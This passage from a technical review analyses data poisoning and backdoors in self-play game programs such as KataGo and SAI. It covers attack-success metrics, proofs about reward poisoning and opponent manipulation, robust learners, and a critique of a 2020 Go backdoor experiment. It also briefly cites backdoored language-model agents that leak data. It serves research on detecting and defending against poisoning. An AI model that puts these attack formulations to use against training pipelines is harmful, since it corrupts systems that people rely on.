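A program's result on this measure can change greatly even when its ordinary play changes little. One of Wang and colleagues' adversaries won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers removed this weakness by barring KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The altered version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, making it only about 31 Elo points weaker.

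Clean KataGo already scores so high on exploitability that poisoning could hardly raise the score. The computing power needed to find a winning strategy may be a better basis for comparison. Finding the passing trick took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An experimenter could train adversaries against the clean and poisoned programs with equal computing power and see which program was beaten sooner. This test would not show whether an adversary had found the planted weakness or a natural one, and it could easily miss a trigger that nobody would play by accident.

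### Attack success and false triggers

When the experimenter knows the trigger, a direct test is possible. *Angel or Demon* (2026), on backdoors in reinforcement learning, defines the attack success rate as the fraction of trigger occurrences in which the program takes the attacker's chosen action:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s_i^{\text{trigger}}) = a_i^{\text{target}}\big]$$

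Here $N$ is the number of occurrences, $s_i^{\text{trigger}}$ is a position with the trigger, $a_i^{\text{target}}$ is the attacker's target action, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. The false-trigger rate is the same fraction for positions without the trigger. Those positions should include near misses, such as the trigger with one stone moved.

The clean program needs the same test as the poisoned one. If the clean program already plays the attacker's move in 60% of trigger positions, a 90% attack success rate for the poisoned program is an increase of only 30 percentage points. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed reporting this difference after finding that the trigger was not the main reason for the high success rates of some attacks on language models.

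*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored language-model agents on 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 without. The attack worked in more than 94% of cases in every configuration. One-word triggers caused false alarms in 0.8–1.2% of ordinary queries, compared with 0.2–0.3% for two-word triggers.

Attack success does not measure normal performance. *TrojanTO* (2025) measures normal performance separately, as a fraction of the clean program's score. *UNIDOOR* (2025) combines the two in a harmonic mean, so a low figure for either pulls the result down. The combined figure is convenient for ranking attacks, but it doesn't show which part failed. In a board game, it also matters whether the chosen move loses the game, since a program with enough search may recover from one bad move.

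Ordinary matches are almost useless for finding a backdoor. Suppose the trigger occurs in one game in 100,000 and always makes the poisoned program lose, while all other games are even. Its expected score falls from 50% to 49.9995%. Detecting that difference would take nearly 80 billion games, and if the trigger never comes up in the matches, they can't reveal the backdoor at all.

### Comparing the policies directly

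Experimenters can also give both networks the same fixed set of positions and compare their move probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

where $P$ is the clean policy, $Q$ is the poisoned one and the sum runs over all legal moves. It is zero if the policies are identical. Suppose there are two moves, to which the clean policy gives 99% and 1% and the poisoned policy gives 80% and 20%. Then

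$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.80} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.20} \approx 0.18$$

With the policies the other way round, the result is 0.43, so a report has to state the direction.

The divergence can reveal changes too small to affect the win rate, but it does not show whether they matter. Switching between two equally good moves can produce a large divergence. Averaging can also hide a backdoor. If the example above is the only disagreement in 10,000 positions, the average divergence is about 0.00002. Positions with the trigger therefore need a separate average.

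The baseline has to come from clean runs, which may differ most in rare positions, where a backdoor would be. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared five self-play runs of a game in which players exchange hints. The runs differed by 1.5–2.9 percentage points beyond sampling noise in common kinds of situation, and by 7.5–10.8 points in the three most variable kinds, each of which accounted for less than 1% of plays. A large divergence in a rare position is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless it exceeds the divergence between clean runs in that same position.

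### Dose-response curves and thresholds

A dose-response curve shows how the effect changes with the poison share. It needs a clean group at zero and several poison shares, usually spaced by a constant factor (0.01%, 0.1%, 1%), with repeated runs and a confidence interval at each. One run per share can be badly misleading. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one attack poisoned 0.3% of the training steps of a Qbert-playing program. Its success rate averaged 55.6% with a standard deviation of 39.3 points, so a single run might have shown near-total success or near-total failure.

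Two training runs are not much more reliable than one. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a robot arm on increasing numbers of examples. With 100 examples, one run of a particular method succeeded in six of ten trials and another in none. With 200, the two runs scored three and seven, but the run that scored seven scored only two when it was re-tested. It was unclear whether the dip in success at 100 examples was real.

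One significant result is not enough to show that poisoning works only above a certain share of corrupted games. The experimenter should decide in advance what size of effect counts. The whole confidence interval should then lie above that size at some share and at every higher share tested, and below it at the next lower share tested. The threshold is between those two shares, and the gap between them limits how precisely anyone can state it.

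Showing that the lower share does not work is often the harder part. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates that a behaviour seen in none of 50 runs could still have a true probability as high as 7.1%. By the same method, a backdoor that failed in all five runs could still succeed up to 43% of the time. Testing many shares also makes false alarms more likely. Five independent tests at 5% significance have a 23% chance of producing at least one, so Patterson and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 1% for each test.

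There may be no threshold. The linear feedback model predicts that the effect rises smoothly with the poison share, though sharpened visit counts could create a tipping point. The effect may also depend on the number of corrupted games instead of their share. To distinguish between the two, an experimenter could put 1,000 corrupted games into runs of 100,000 and one million games, and repeat the larger run with 10,000 corrupted games.

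## What has been proved about altered game records and manipulated opponents

Most proofs about poisoned games concern a simpler problem than self-play. The learner must work out how to play from a fixed set of recorded games, some of them corrupted. Its own later games never enter the data, which makes the effect of corruption much easier to calculate.

### Markov games and their equilibria

A two-player zero-sum Markov game moves through states, such as the positions on a board. In each state, both players choose an action at the same time. One player then receives a reward $r$ and the other $-r$, and the two actions, sometimes together with chance, determine the next state. The game lasts $H$ steps, and each player tries to maximize their total reward. Chess and Go fit this definition if only one player has a real choice on each turn and all rewards before the end of the game are zero.

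A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same average result, called the value of the game. The usual measure of a learner's error is the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities, which is zero only at an equilibrium.

### Installing a policy by changing rewards

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how an attacker could make learners adopt a chosen policy by changing only the recorded rewards. (KataGo's author is a different Wu.) The attacker sees all the records, picks a target action for every player in every state, and looks for the smallest total change in rewards that makes the learners adopt those actions. The attacker does not know the learners' algorithm and assumes only that they will play a dominant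 action if they have one. The changed rewards must therefore make each target action better than every alternative by a margin $\iota$, whatever the other players do.

Attacking each player separately would waste effort. In an example from the paper, two players each choose between two actions. If both choose the first, each gets 3. If both choose the second, each gets 0. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first gets 1 and the other gets 2. The first action is already dominant, so an attacker who wants it played doesn't need to change anything. But records that leave out the other player's actions show only rewards of 3 and 1 for the first action and 2 and 0 for the second. If the 1s and 2s are the most common, the second action looks better, and an attack designed for a single learner would alter the records unnecessarily.

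The learner's uncertainty makes the attack harder. A cautious learner does not fully trust an average taken from a few games, so it considers every game whose true payoffs might lie within some distance $\rho$ of the recorded averages. The target action has to be dominant in all of these plausible games. If $\hat R$ is the average recorded reward, a one-step game requires

$$\hat R(\text{target}) - \rho \;\ge\; \hat R(\text{alternative}) + \rho + \iota$$

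When rewards lie between $-b$ and $b$, the attacker can always achieve this if $\iota \le 2b - 2\rho$. For a game of $H$ steps, the condition becomes $\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\rho$, because uncertainty accumulates over a longer game.

Because $\rho$ shrinks as records accumulate, more data makes the attack easier, provided that the attacker can alter as many records as necessary. For a game with 50 steps, 1,000 states, two actions for each player and rewards between −1 and 1, the guarantee requires about 40,000 records of every combination of step, state and actions, or 8 billion in total, under a standard formula for $\rho$ (at 95% confidence). An attack might succeed with far fewer, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, Wu and colleagues also proved that if even one combination is missing from the records, the attacker cannot force some learners to adopt the target.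 Records of Go games would always have such gaps, since no set of games comes close to covering every position.

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, relaxed the goal. In a zero-sum game, they only require the target policy to be the unique Nash equilibrium. It has to be unique because a learner that finds several equilibria might choose another one. They proved that a pair of fixed policies is the unique equilibrium exactly when, in every state, each player would do strictly worse by switching alone. With a margin $\iota$, this means

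$$Q(s, a_1, \pi_2^\dagger) + \iota \;\le\; Q(s, \pi_1^\dagger, \pi_2^\dagger) \;\le\; Q(s, \pi_1^\dagger, a_2) - \iota$$

where

- $Q(s, a_1, a_2)$ is the total reward that the first player can expect after the two actions in state $s$, if both sides then play as well as possible;
- $\pi_1^\dagger$ and $\pi_2^\dagger$ are the target actions in that state;
- $a_1$ and $a_2$ stand for any other actions.

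The attack succeeds if and only if every game that the learner finds plausible satisfies the strict form of these inequalities. Let $D^\dagger$ be the altered data, $T(D^\dagger)$ the set of plausible games, and $U(\pi^\dagger;\iota)$ the set of games that satisfy the inequalities with the margin. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{r^\dagger} \sum_{k,h} \big| r_h^{(k)} - r_h^{\dagger(k)} \big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(D^\dagger) \subseteq U(\pi^\dagger;\iota)$$

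where $r_h^{(k)}$ is the original reward at step $h$ of game $k$ and $r_h^{\dagger(k)}$ is the altered one. If the attacker encloses the plausible games in a box around the learner's estimates, this becomes a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. A solution exists whenever the learner's uncertainty about each reward is at most $(b-\iota)/4H$. With rewards up to 1 and a tiny margin, that allows an uncertainty of 0.25 in a one-step game but only 0.005 in a game of 50 steps.

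The inequalities involve only the row and the column of the payoff table that contain the target. When each player has three actions, the attacker therefore needs records of five of the nine combinations. Wu and colleagues tested this on rock-paper-scissors with one record of each of those five and chose "both play rock" as the target. The attack that changed the data least altered two results, so that paper lost very slightly to rock instead of beating it. The earlier attack requires a dominant action and cannot handle these data because four combinations are missing.

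An attacker can use the method to make a player predictable, but generally can't install an equilibrium in which players randomise, because tiny changes in the rewards shift the probabilities of their actions.

### How many records this takes

In matching pennies, each player chooses one of two actions, and the first player's payoffs are

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability. Suppose the data contain 10,000 records of each of the four combinations, every reward must lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker wants the first row and first column to be the unique equilibrium. The following illustrative calculation ignores sampling error.

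The first player already prefers the first row, which gives it 1 against the first column, while the second row gives it −1. The second player would rather switch to the second column, where the first player gets −1. The attacker therefore has to raise the average in the top right cell above the average in the top left one, a gap of 2. Changing one record from −1 to 1 raises the top right average by 2/10,000, so the attacker has to change all 10,000 records in that cell to make the two averages equal. Changing one more record, in the top left cell, makes the second player strictly prefer the first column. The total is about 25% of the 40,000 records.

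Now suppose that each cell contains a nearly even mixture of wins and losses, so that the averages are +0.01 and −0.01 in place of +1 and −1. The gap is then 0.02, and 101 changed records, about 0.25% of the total, are enough. In general, the attacker has to alter a fraction of roughly

$$w \cdot \frac{g}{2b}$$

of all records, where $g$ is the gap and $w$ is the fraction of records in the cell whose average has to change (here 1/4). A rare position makes $w$ small, which is the effect of the local share. If these four cells made up only one in a thousand of a larger set of records, the two attacks would need 0.025% and 0.00025% of it.

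The attack that needs only a small share of corrupted records also does little harm. A player who always chooses the first row loses at most 0.01 per game to an opponent who has noticed if the true payoffs are ±0.01, but loses 1 per game if they are ±1. A small share of poisoned records can therefore do serious damage to a single decision only if the records of that decision are also a small part of the data.

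An attacker must change more records if the learner accounts for sampling error. With 10,000 wins and losses in a cell, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 0.02 to each side. The learner will prefer the target only if the intervals do not overlap for either player. The attacker then has to change about 400 records, or 1%, up from 0.25%.

Wu and colleagues also ran a version of matching pennies with random rewards. In the largest of their three data sets, making the target an equilibrium took a total reward change of 99.5, compared with 198.4 for making it dominant. They measured only the total size of the changes, so many small changes can count the same as a few large ones. An attacker in Go or chess cannot make small changes, because a loss can only be turned into a draw or a win.

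### Learners built to withstand corruption

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, studied how to defend against corrupted records. Their attacker inspects all the records and replaces any fraction $\varepsilon$ of them with anything, including false states and actions. The abstract describes corrupted game histories, but a record in the formal model is a single step, so $\varepsilon$ is a share of positions, not of games. In this model, rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another are linear functions of $d$ known features.

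Their learner works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the $Q$ values by a form of regression that resists outliers. In most versions it then makes a pessimistic adjustment for each player where data are scarce. It solves the small zero-sum game in each state and carries the resulting value back to the step before. How far it ends up from equilibrium depends on how much of the game the data cover:

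| Assumption about the data | Error due to corruption |
|---|---|
| The corrupted data cover all features well | $H^2 d\,\varepsilon$ |
| The corrupted data cover equilibrium play and one-sided departures from it, and only rewards and next states are false | $H^2 d\,\varepsilon$ |
| Only the clean data had that coverage, and anything may be false | $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
| As in the row above, but no features are close to zero | $H^2 d^{3}\varepsilon$ |

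These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The square root matters most when the poison share is small. If the share falls from 1% to 0.01%, an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 100, but one proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ falls only by a factor of 10.

Nika and colleagues also proved that, for any learning method, there is a game and a way of corrupting the data that leaves the learner at least a constant times $Hd\varepsilon$ away from equilibrium, with a probability of at least one in four. The best of their guarantees is therefore optimal in $\varepsilon$ but larger than this lower bound by a factor of $H$. In this setting, more games reduce the error due to limited data, but the error due to corruption depends on the share of corrupted records rather than their number, so it stays the same as long as that share does.

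Matching pennies illustrates where the factor $d$ comes from. If each of $d$ equally common cells has its own feature, an attacker who puts all the corrupted records into one cell corrupts a fraction $d\varepsilon$ of it. With 1,000 such cells and a poison share of 0.1%, every record in one cell could be false. The lower bound is then of the same order as $H$, the most a player can win when the reward at each step is at most 1. A table of Go positions would have far more than 1,000 cells, so a guarantee of this kind is not useful there.

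The coverage condition in the middle rows of the table is also demanding, because the data must show what happens when one player follows the equilibrium policy and the other does anything else. Even without an attacker, records of both players following it are not enough, since a learner can't tell that a policy is safe without seeing how departures from it turn out. Self-play games between strong copies of a program probably contain few bad moves and few refutations of them, although the random noise in training games adds some.

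The learner usually also has to know $\varepsilon$, the share of poisoned data. If the data do not cover all features well, then for any method that succeeds on clean data but is not given $\varepsilon$, there are two games such that the method ends at least 1/2 away from equilibrium in one of them, again with a probability of at least one in four.

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, come closer to self-play, because the players in their model learn while they play each other. Two players repeat a one-step zero-sum game for $T$ rounds, and in each round a learning algorithm gives each player a strategy. The corruption is the total distance, $\hat C_x$ or $\hat C_y$, between the strategies that the algorithm gave a player and the ones that the player actually used. The researchers designed an algorithm that does not need to know these totals. With it,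 the players' average strategies end up within about

$$\frac{\hat C_x + \hat C_y}{T}$$

of equilibrium, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Suppose that an attacker dictates one player's strategy in 1,000 rounds out of a million. Each of these rounds adds at most 2 to the total, so the distance from equilibrium is on the order of 0.002.

A player's regret is how much more it would have won by using the best single strategy throughout. Its own departures from the algorithm add to its regret in full, but its opponent's departures add only their square root. In the example, the honest player's total regret is therefore at most about 45, ignoring constants, compared with 2,000 for the player the attacker controls.

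This guarantee does not grow in proportion to the number of actions, unlike the guarantee for recorded games. This is probably because players in this model learn the expected payoff of all their actions in every round, so an attacker can't concentrate the corruption on an action they rarely try. A self-play program, by contrast, learns mostly about the moves it makes. The guarantee also covers the average of all strategies used during training, whereas AlphaZero plays with its latest network.

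### When rewards cannot be poisoned

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, proved exactly when an attacker can install a target policy in a single learner in a fixed environment with little total change to the rewards. The learner gathers its own data over $T$ episodes, and the attacker can alter each reward before the learner sees it. An environment is attackable if the attacker can make any learner whose average regret tends to zero follow the target policy in almost all episodes, with a total reward change that becomes negligible compared with $T$.

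As in the work on robust learners, rewards are linear functions of known features. Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the altered parameters of the reward function. The test is to calculate

$$\iota^* = \max_{\theta^\dagger}\; \min_{s,\; a \neq \pi^\dagger(s)} \Big[ Q_{\theta^\dagger}\big(s, \pi^\dagger(s)\big) - Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) \Big]$$

over the states that the target policy visits. The altered parameters must stay within a size limit and must leave the reward of every target action unchanged. The environment is attackable if and only if $\iota^*$ is positive.

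When it is, the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone and lowers the others. The learner then tries non-target actions less often, so the attacker has fewer rewards to alter. If the learner strays in roughly $\sqrt T$ of $T$ episodes, the attacker interferes in 1% of the first 10,000 episodes but only 0.1% of the first million. The poison share falls towards zero even though every reward for a non-target action may be false. With fixed records, a shrinking share of corruption does less and less harm. The result is different here because the learner stops collecting evidence about the actions that the attacker has made to look bad. But the attack requires control over the reward in every episode, which a volunteer who supplies 1% of the games does not have.

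Some environments are not attackable because their features prevent the rewards of different actions from varying independently. In a one-step example, if the target action's features are halfway between those of two other actions, its reward is always the average of theirs, and no change to the parameters can make it better than both. A neural network also links similar positions through shared parameters, which might limit attacks on self-play in a similar way, but the theorem does not cover a network whose features change during training.

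Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their criterion on three simulated control tasks, including a running robot called Half-Cheetah. They trained a network to find features that made each task approximately linear, then applied the test to those features. Because training is random, the test classed the same task as attackable in some runs and resistant in others. The researchers collected 100 attackable and 100 resistant examples per task and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97–100% of the examples classed as attackable, and the attack failed in 88–93% of those classed as resistant. The prediction applies only to the features the network found, so a resistant result does not guarantee that the original task is safe.

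The attack in the proof also requires full knowledge of the environment. Another version is designed for an attacker who has to estimate the environment. Under several further conditions, its total cost grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. This still becomes negligible relative to $T$ as $T$ grows, but more slowly than with full knowledge.

### An attacker who controls the opponent

An attacker who can't touch the records may still be able to influence them by playing against the learner. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who controls the other player, called the peer, while the victim is learning. The peer has a default policy $\pi_1^0$, and the attacker wants to change it as little as possible to avoid notice. The attacker's problem is

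$$\min_{\pi_1} \text{Cost}(\pi_1, \pi_1^0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_2(\pi_1, \pi_2^\dagger) \ge \rho_2(\pi_1, \pi_2) + \iota$$

Here $\rho_2$ is the victim's average return and $\pi_2^\dagger$ is the target policy. The condition applies to every fixed policy $\pi_2$ that differs from the target in a state the target visits. The cost measures the change in the peer's action probabilities. The game does not have to be zero-sum, because the problem involves only the victim's rewards.

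A one-step example in the paper shows how limited this attacker is. The peer chooses $a$ or $b$, and the victim chooses $a$, $b$ or a safe action. The victim gets a reward of 1 for matching the peer, 0 for failing to match, and a fixed $r$ between 0 and 1 for the safe action. By default the peer always plays $a$, so the victim learns to play $a$. The attacker wants the victim to choose the safe action.

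If the peer plays $a$ with probability $p$, the victim earns $p$ on average from $a$ and $1-p$ from $b$. The larger of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack can work only if $r \ge 0.5 + \iota$, and the peer has to randomise. With $r = 0.6$ and a margin of $\iota = 0.05$, $p$ has to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The smallest sufficient change is to play $b$ 45% of the time. An attacker who could edit the rewards would instead raise $r$ above 1.

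The size of the change needed again depends on how much better the victim's original choice is. If the safe action paid 0.99 and the margin were zero, the peer would have to play $b$ only about 1% of the time. The same calculation applies when the attacker controls the peer in only some of the training games and always plays $b$ in them. With $r = 0.6$ and a margin of 0.05, controlling 1% of the games would achieve nothing.

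For larger games, Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether an attack is possible is NP-hard, by translating any instance of 3-SAT into an attack problem of similar size. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. No one knows an efficient method that always solves it, and a fast general test for attacks would provide one. The attack problem is hard because the peer's actions affect both the victim's rewards and the states that the victim reaches. It is easy to solve if the peer can't influence which states come next and the victim keeps returning to all of them. This easy case doesn't apply to board games, where the opponent's moves always influence the next position. The result concerns the worst case, so attacks on many particular games might still be easy to find.

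The paper also gives bounds on the cost. In any successful attack, it is at least

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar\chi_0 \rVert_\infty}{\lVert R_2 \rVert_\infty + \gamma \lVert V \rVert_\infty}$$

where

- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards;
- $\bar\chi_0$ measures how much the victim could gain under the default policy by departing from the target in one state, divided by how often it would visit that state;
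- $R_2$ holds the victim's rewards and $V$ the values of the states under the target policy;
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ denotes the largest absolute entry.

An upper bound holds under the two conditions that make the problem easy, if some peer policy achieves the required margin. In the one-step example with $r = 0.6$ and a margin of 0.05, the lower bound is 0.2 and the upper bound is 1.8. The probability of each of the peer's two actions changes by 0.45, so the true cost is 0.9 and neither bound is tight.

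The researchers first tested attacks in two environments small enough to list every state in a table. In one, the victim moved between nine locations and got higher rewards for choosing the same direction as its peer. In the other, the victim stocked a warehouse and the attacker controlled customer demand. An algorithm that adjusted the peer's policy in small steps found attacks that changed that policy less overall than simple hand-written ones did. Attacks were harder when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time, or when the victim accepted a suboptimal policy.

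The other experiments used neural networks. A victim tried to reach a goal on a line or in a plane, and the attacker tried to make it stop a short distance away. On the line, the attacker could block the victim's path. The researchers trained five attackers for each setting and five victims against each attacker. With enough weight on forcing the target behaviour, their method succeeded more often than the hand-written opponents. In the plane, however, an attacker trained against a victim with fixed random parameters did about as well, so modelling the victim's learning may not matter much there. These attackers were present throughout the victim's training, so the results do not show what a small share of hostile games would do.

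In Go, an attacker who controls only the opponent would have to make a bad move win games during training, for instance by losing on purpose whenever the learner plays it. Suppose a sound move wins 50% of games, while the bad move wins 20% against honest opponents and 100% against the attacker. The bad move looks better only if the learner faces the attacker in more than 37.5% of the games where it tries that move. If the share is 1%, the bad move's win rate rises from 20% to 20.8%. A small share of all training games would be enough only if the move came up mostly in games against the attacker.

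### What separates these models from self-play

None of the proofs covers an AlphaZero-type program. They apply to learners that use tables or fixed features, whereas such a program's neural network learns its features from the corrupted data. This could hurt an attacker by diluting a false result, or help by spreading it to similar positions.

The proofs about recorded games also assume that the learner has no information about the game beyond the records. If every record marks a certain final position as a win, the learner treats it as a win. A program with tree search can correct such a result by searching to the end of the game, but it rarely searches that far from the middle of a Go game.

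The two kinds of learner also use a false result differently. A learner that works backwards from the end assumes both sides play their best moves, so a false win changes the values it gives earlier positions only if the opponent can't avoid the line that leads to it. In AlphaZero, a false win raises the value of every position in its game, including positions from which a good opponent would easily have avoided it.

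The bounds for recorded games also limit the error only for a policy learned from a single set of records with a known share of corruption. In self-play, that policy generates the next set, so even games that would count as clean under the theory reflect the earlier error and may lack the coverage that the guarantees require. Tsuchiya and colleagues study two players who keep learning from each other, but in a one-step game whose payoffs the players observe directly. No theorem here determines how much of an error survives from one generation of self-play games to the next.

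## The 2020 experiment that planted a backdoor in a Go program

None of the proofs covers a neural network that plays Go with tree search. Shen and Xia, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, attacked one in 2020. Earlier work on poisoning had mostly used environments that researchers built for the purpose, and Shen and Xia wanted to show that the attack works on a real program. They reported that 150 corrupted games were enough to plant a backdoor.

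### How the attack worked

The program was SAI, short for "Sensible Artificial Intelligence". According to CuriosAI, which publishes the code, SAI derives from version 0.17 of Leela Zero and can play with any komi, the points that compensate a player for moving second. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) says Leela Zero is known as one of the most faithful reimplementations of AlphaGo Zero. SAI's network and search were therefore of the AlphaZero type, but the experiment did not use AlphaZero-type training.

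Shen and Xia further trained a SAI network that had already learned to play, using a fixed set of game records. The set combined 4,511 games between humans and computers with added corrupted games. Each corrupted game contained a fixed sequence of moves that included the trigger and the reply the network was supposed to learn. The game then continued to a result, and Shen and Xia chose which side won.

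The inserted moves affect the network's policy, and the chosen results affect its value estimates. Records of human games contain no search probabilities, so the obvious policy target is the move played, with a probability of 100%. Repeating the planted reply in every corrupted game therefore raises its policy probability regardless of who wins. An attacker who wants the program to play the reply also needs to record wins for the side that plays it. Recording losses for the side that plays a sound alternative can steer the program away from that move.

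Shen and Xia found that 150 corrupted games changed the network's estimates of its winning chances and its choice of moves, but they found no effect with 149. The planted behaviour appeared in 50–60% of trials, but in only 20–25% when the planted move lost stones.

### Why the search often refused the planted move

Shen and Xia attributed the program's resistance to its search, particularly the rule for choosing a move when the search ends. In competition, AlphaZero-type programs usually play the move with the most visits. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) points out a weakness of this rule. If the search is late to find a strong reply to a move, the move's average value drops quickly, but it can keep the most visits for some time. The program could therefore choose a planted move that the network's policy strongly recommends, because the move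 could collect visits before the search finds the refutation.

SAI's parent program has a different rule. The release notes for version 0.17 of Leela Zero list the use of lower confidence bounds to choose the move. In its usual statistical form, the bound is

$$\text{LCB}(a) = Q(a) - z\,\frac{s_a}{\sqrt{N(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value of move $a$, $N(a)$ is its number of visits, $s_a$ is the spread of the values that the search found after it, and $z$ sets the degree of caution. The program plays the move with the highest bound. *Diversifying AI* (2023) uses a variant that reverses the sign of the exploration term in the search rule, so that a rarely visited move gets a penalty instead of a bonus.

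Here is an invented example with 800 visits, values expressed as win probabilities, a spread of 20 percentage points and $z = 2$:

| Move | Visits | Average win probability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted move, refuted late | 480 | 45% | 43% |
| Sound move | 316 | 50% | 48% |
| Barely searched move | 4 | 60% | 40% |

The lower bound selects the sound move, whereas choosing by visits would select the planted move and choosing by average value would select the move the search has barely examined.

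This protection depends on correct value estimates. If false wins had raised the planted move's average to 55%, its bound would be 53% and the program would play it. This dependence probably explains why the backdoor worked less often when the planted move lost stones. The search reaches the capture within a few moves, and the network has learned from many clean games that losing stones for nothing is bad. When a move does its damage slowly, the search doesn't go far enough ahead to reach that damage.

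### 150 games or 149

The claimed threshold is implausibly sharp. The corrupted share is 150 of 4,661 games in one case and 149 of 4,660 in the other, and both round to 3.2%. Leaving out one game removes only 0.7% of the corrupted data. If the trigger never occurred in the background games, then in both cases every game containing it was corrupted.

A single training run can still have a tipping point. The network's probabilities shift gradually, but its preferred move changes abruptly when one probability or value overtakes another, and in a particular run the 150th game might trigger that change. The tipping point would probably move if the network received the same games in a different order. Shen and Xia report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the difference they found could be due to chance rather than the extra game. If the attack worked in half of all training runs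 with either 149 or 150 games, one run at each number would produce a failure at 149 and a success at 150 a quarter of the time. An experimenter who lowers the number step by step until an attack fails will also find a boundary somewhere, even if the true success rate falls gradually.

For comparison, Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, repeated their experiments with ten random seeds and defined success in advance. They trained a small network to tell whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, a calculation needed to play the game Nim perfectly. They added wrong labels to imitate those that arise in self-play when a player wins from a losing position. A run counted as successful if the network exceeded 95% accuracy on test data within 7.5 million training steps. For strings of length 100,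 more than 5% wrong labels hindered learning.

That figure is better supported than Shen and Xia's 3.2%, but it concerns general weakening. It also comes from an unusually fragile task, since changing a single symbol reverses the correct answer. The clean runs are more useful here. As the strings got longer, more of the ten runs failed even when every label was correct, so one failed run at 149 corrupted games is weak evidence that 149 is too few.

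The attack may also depend on the number of corrupted games rather than their share, so 3.2% may not be the right way to express the result. If 150 corrupted games still worked with the background doubled to 9,022 games, the poison share would be 1.6%. The number of training steps matters too, because it determines how often the network trains on each corrupted game.

The result supports the claim that 150 corrupted games were enough in this experiment. It is unknown whether 100 would often have worked or 150 would often have failed.

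### What the matches and activation rates can establish

Matches of ten games between the poisoned and the clean network ended 6:4 and 8:2. These scores may look like evidence that the poisoning did no harm, or even that it made the program stronger, but they are compatible with very different outcomes:

| Match score | 95% interval for the true win rate | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 6:4 | 26–88% | from about −180 to +340 |
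| 8:2 | 44–97% | from about −40 to +600 |

Two equally strong players would produce a score of 8:2 or a more lopsided one, in either direction, in 11% of ten-game matches. The chance of at least one such score in two matches is 21%. Combining the two matches gives 14:6, with an interval of 46–88% for the win rate, so the players could still be equally strong. Combining them also assumes that both matches measured the same thing.

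Braun rated his chess program using 100-game matches, with 50 openings played once from each side. At the largest search budget, the 95% interval for the rating was about 90 points wide, compared with more than 500 for a 6:4 result, partly because draws make chess results less variable than Go results. Even 100 games would have been too few to detect a 20-point loss of strength.

If the clean network was the original SAI network, any difference could have come from the further training on human–computer games. A fair comparison requires a second network with the same training on the same 4,511 games, but without the corrupted ones.

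The activation rates raise a similar problem, because strong, untampered Go programs also blunder when odd stones appear on the board. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) tested four public programs by adding one or two stones to a position in places where they did not affect the outcome. An attack counted as successful only if the program then made a mistake obvious to a beginner. Attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against networks playing without search, and in more than 58% against programs using 50 search simulations per move.

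The second figure is close to Shen and Xia's 50–60%, although no training data had been changed. But the 2022 attack searched for a harmful placement in each position, while a backdoor uses the same trigger every time and produces a reply the attacker chose in advance. A clean network would make that reply only by chance. Still, the activation rate means little until someone measures how often the clean network makes the same move. For a move that loses stones, the clean network's rate is probably near zero, so the lower figure of 20–25% may be the better evidence that the training planted a backdoor.

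SAI also has weaknesses that nobody planted. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists it among the programs that lose to the cyclic attack, which exploits these networks' difficulty with large rings of stones.

### From fixed records to self-play

The experiment's main limitation is that the program trained only on a fixed set of records. Shen and Xia measured the shift after one round of training, but they did not measure the feedback model's $k$, the part of the shift that carries over into the program's next self-play games.

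In SAI's normal training on a 9×9 board, as described in *SAI* (2019), each network played about 2,000 games before a newly trained one replaced it. Training used the games of the last 4 to 20 networks, or roughly 8,000 to 40,000 games. A single batch of 150 corrupted games would have made up 0.4% to 2% of that data and dropped out after at most 20 replacements. Keeping the share at 3.2% would have required about 65 corrupted games for every new network. In Wu's main KataGo run, which produced 4.2 million games in 19 days, the same share would be about 134,000 games.

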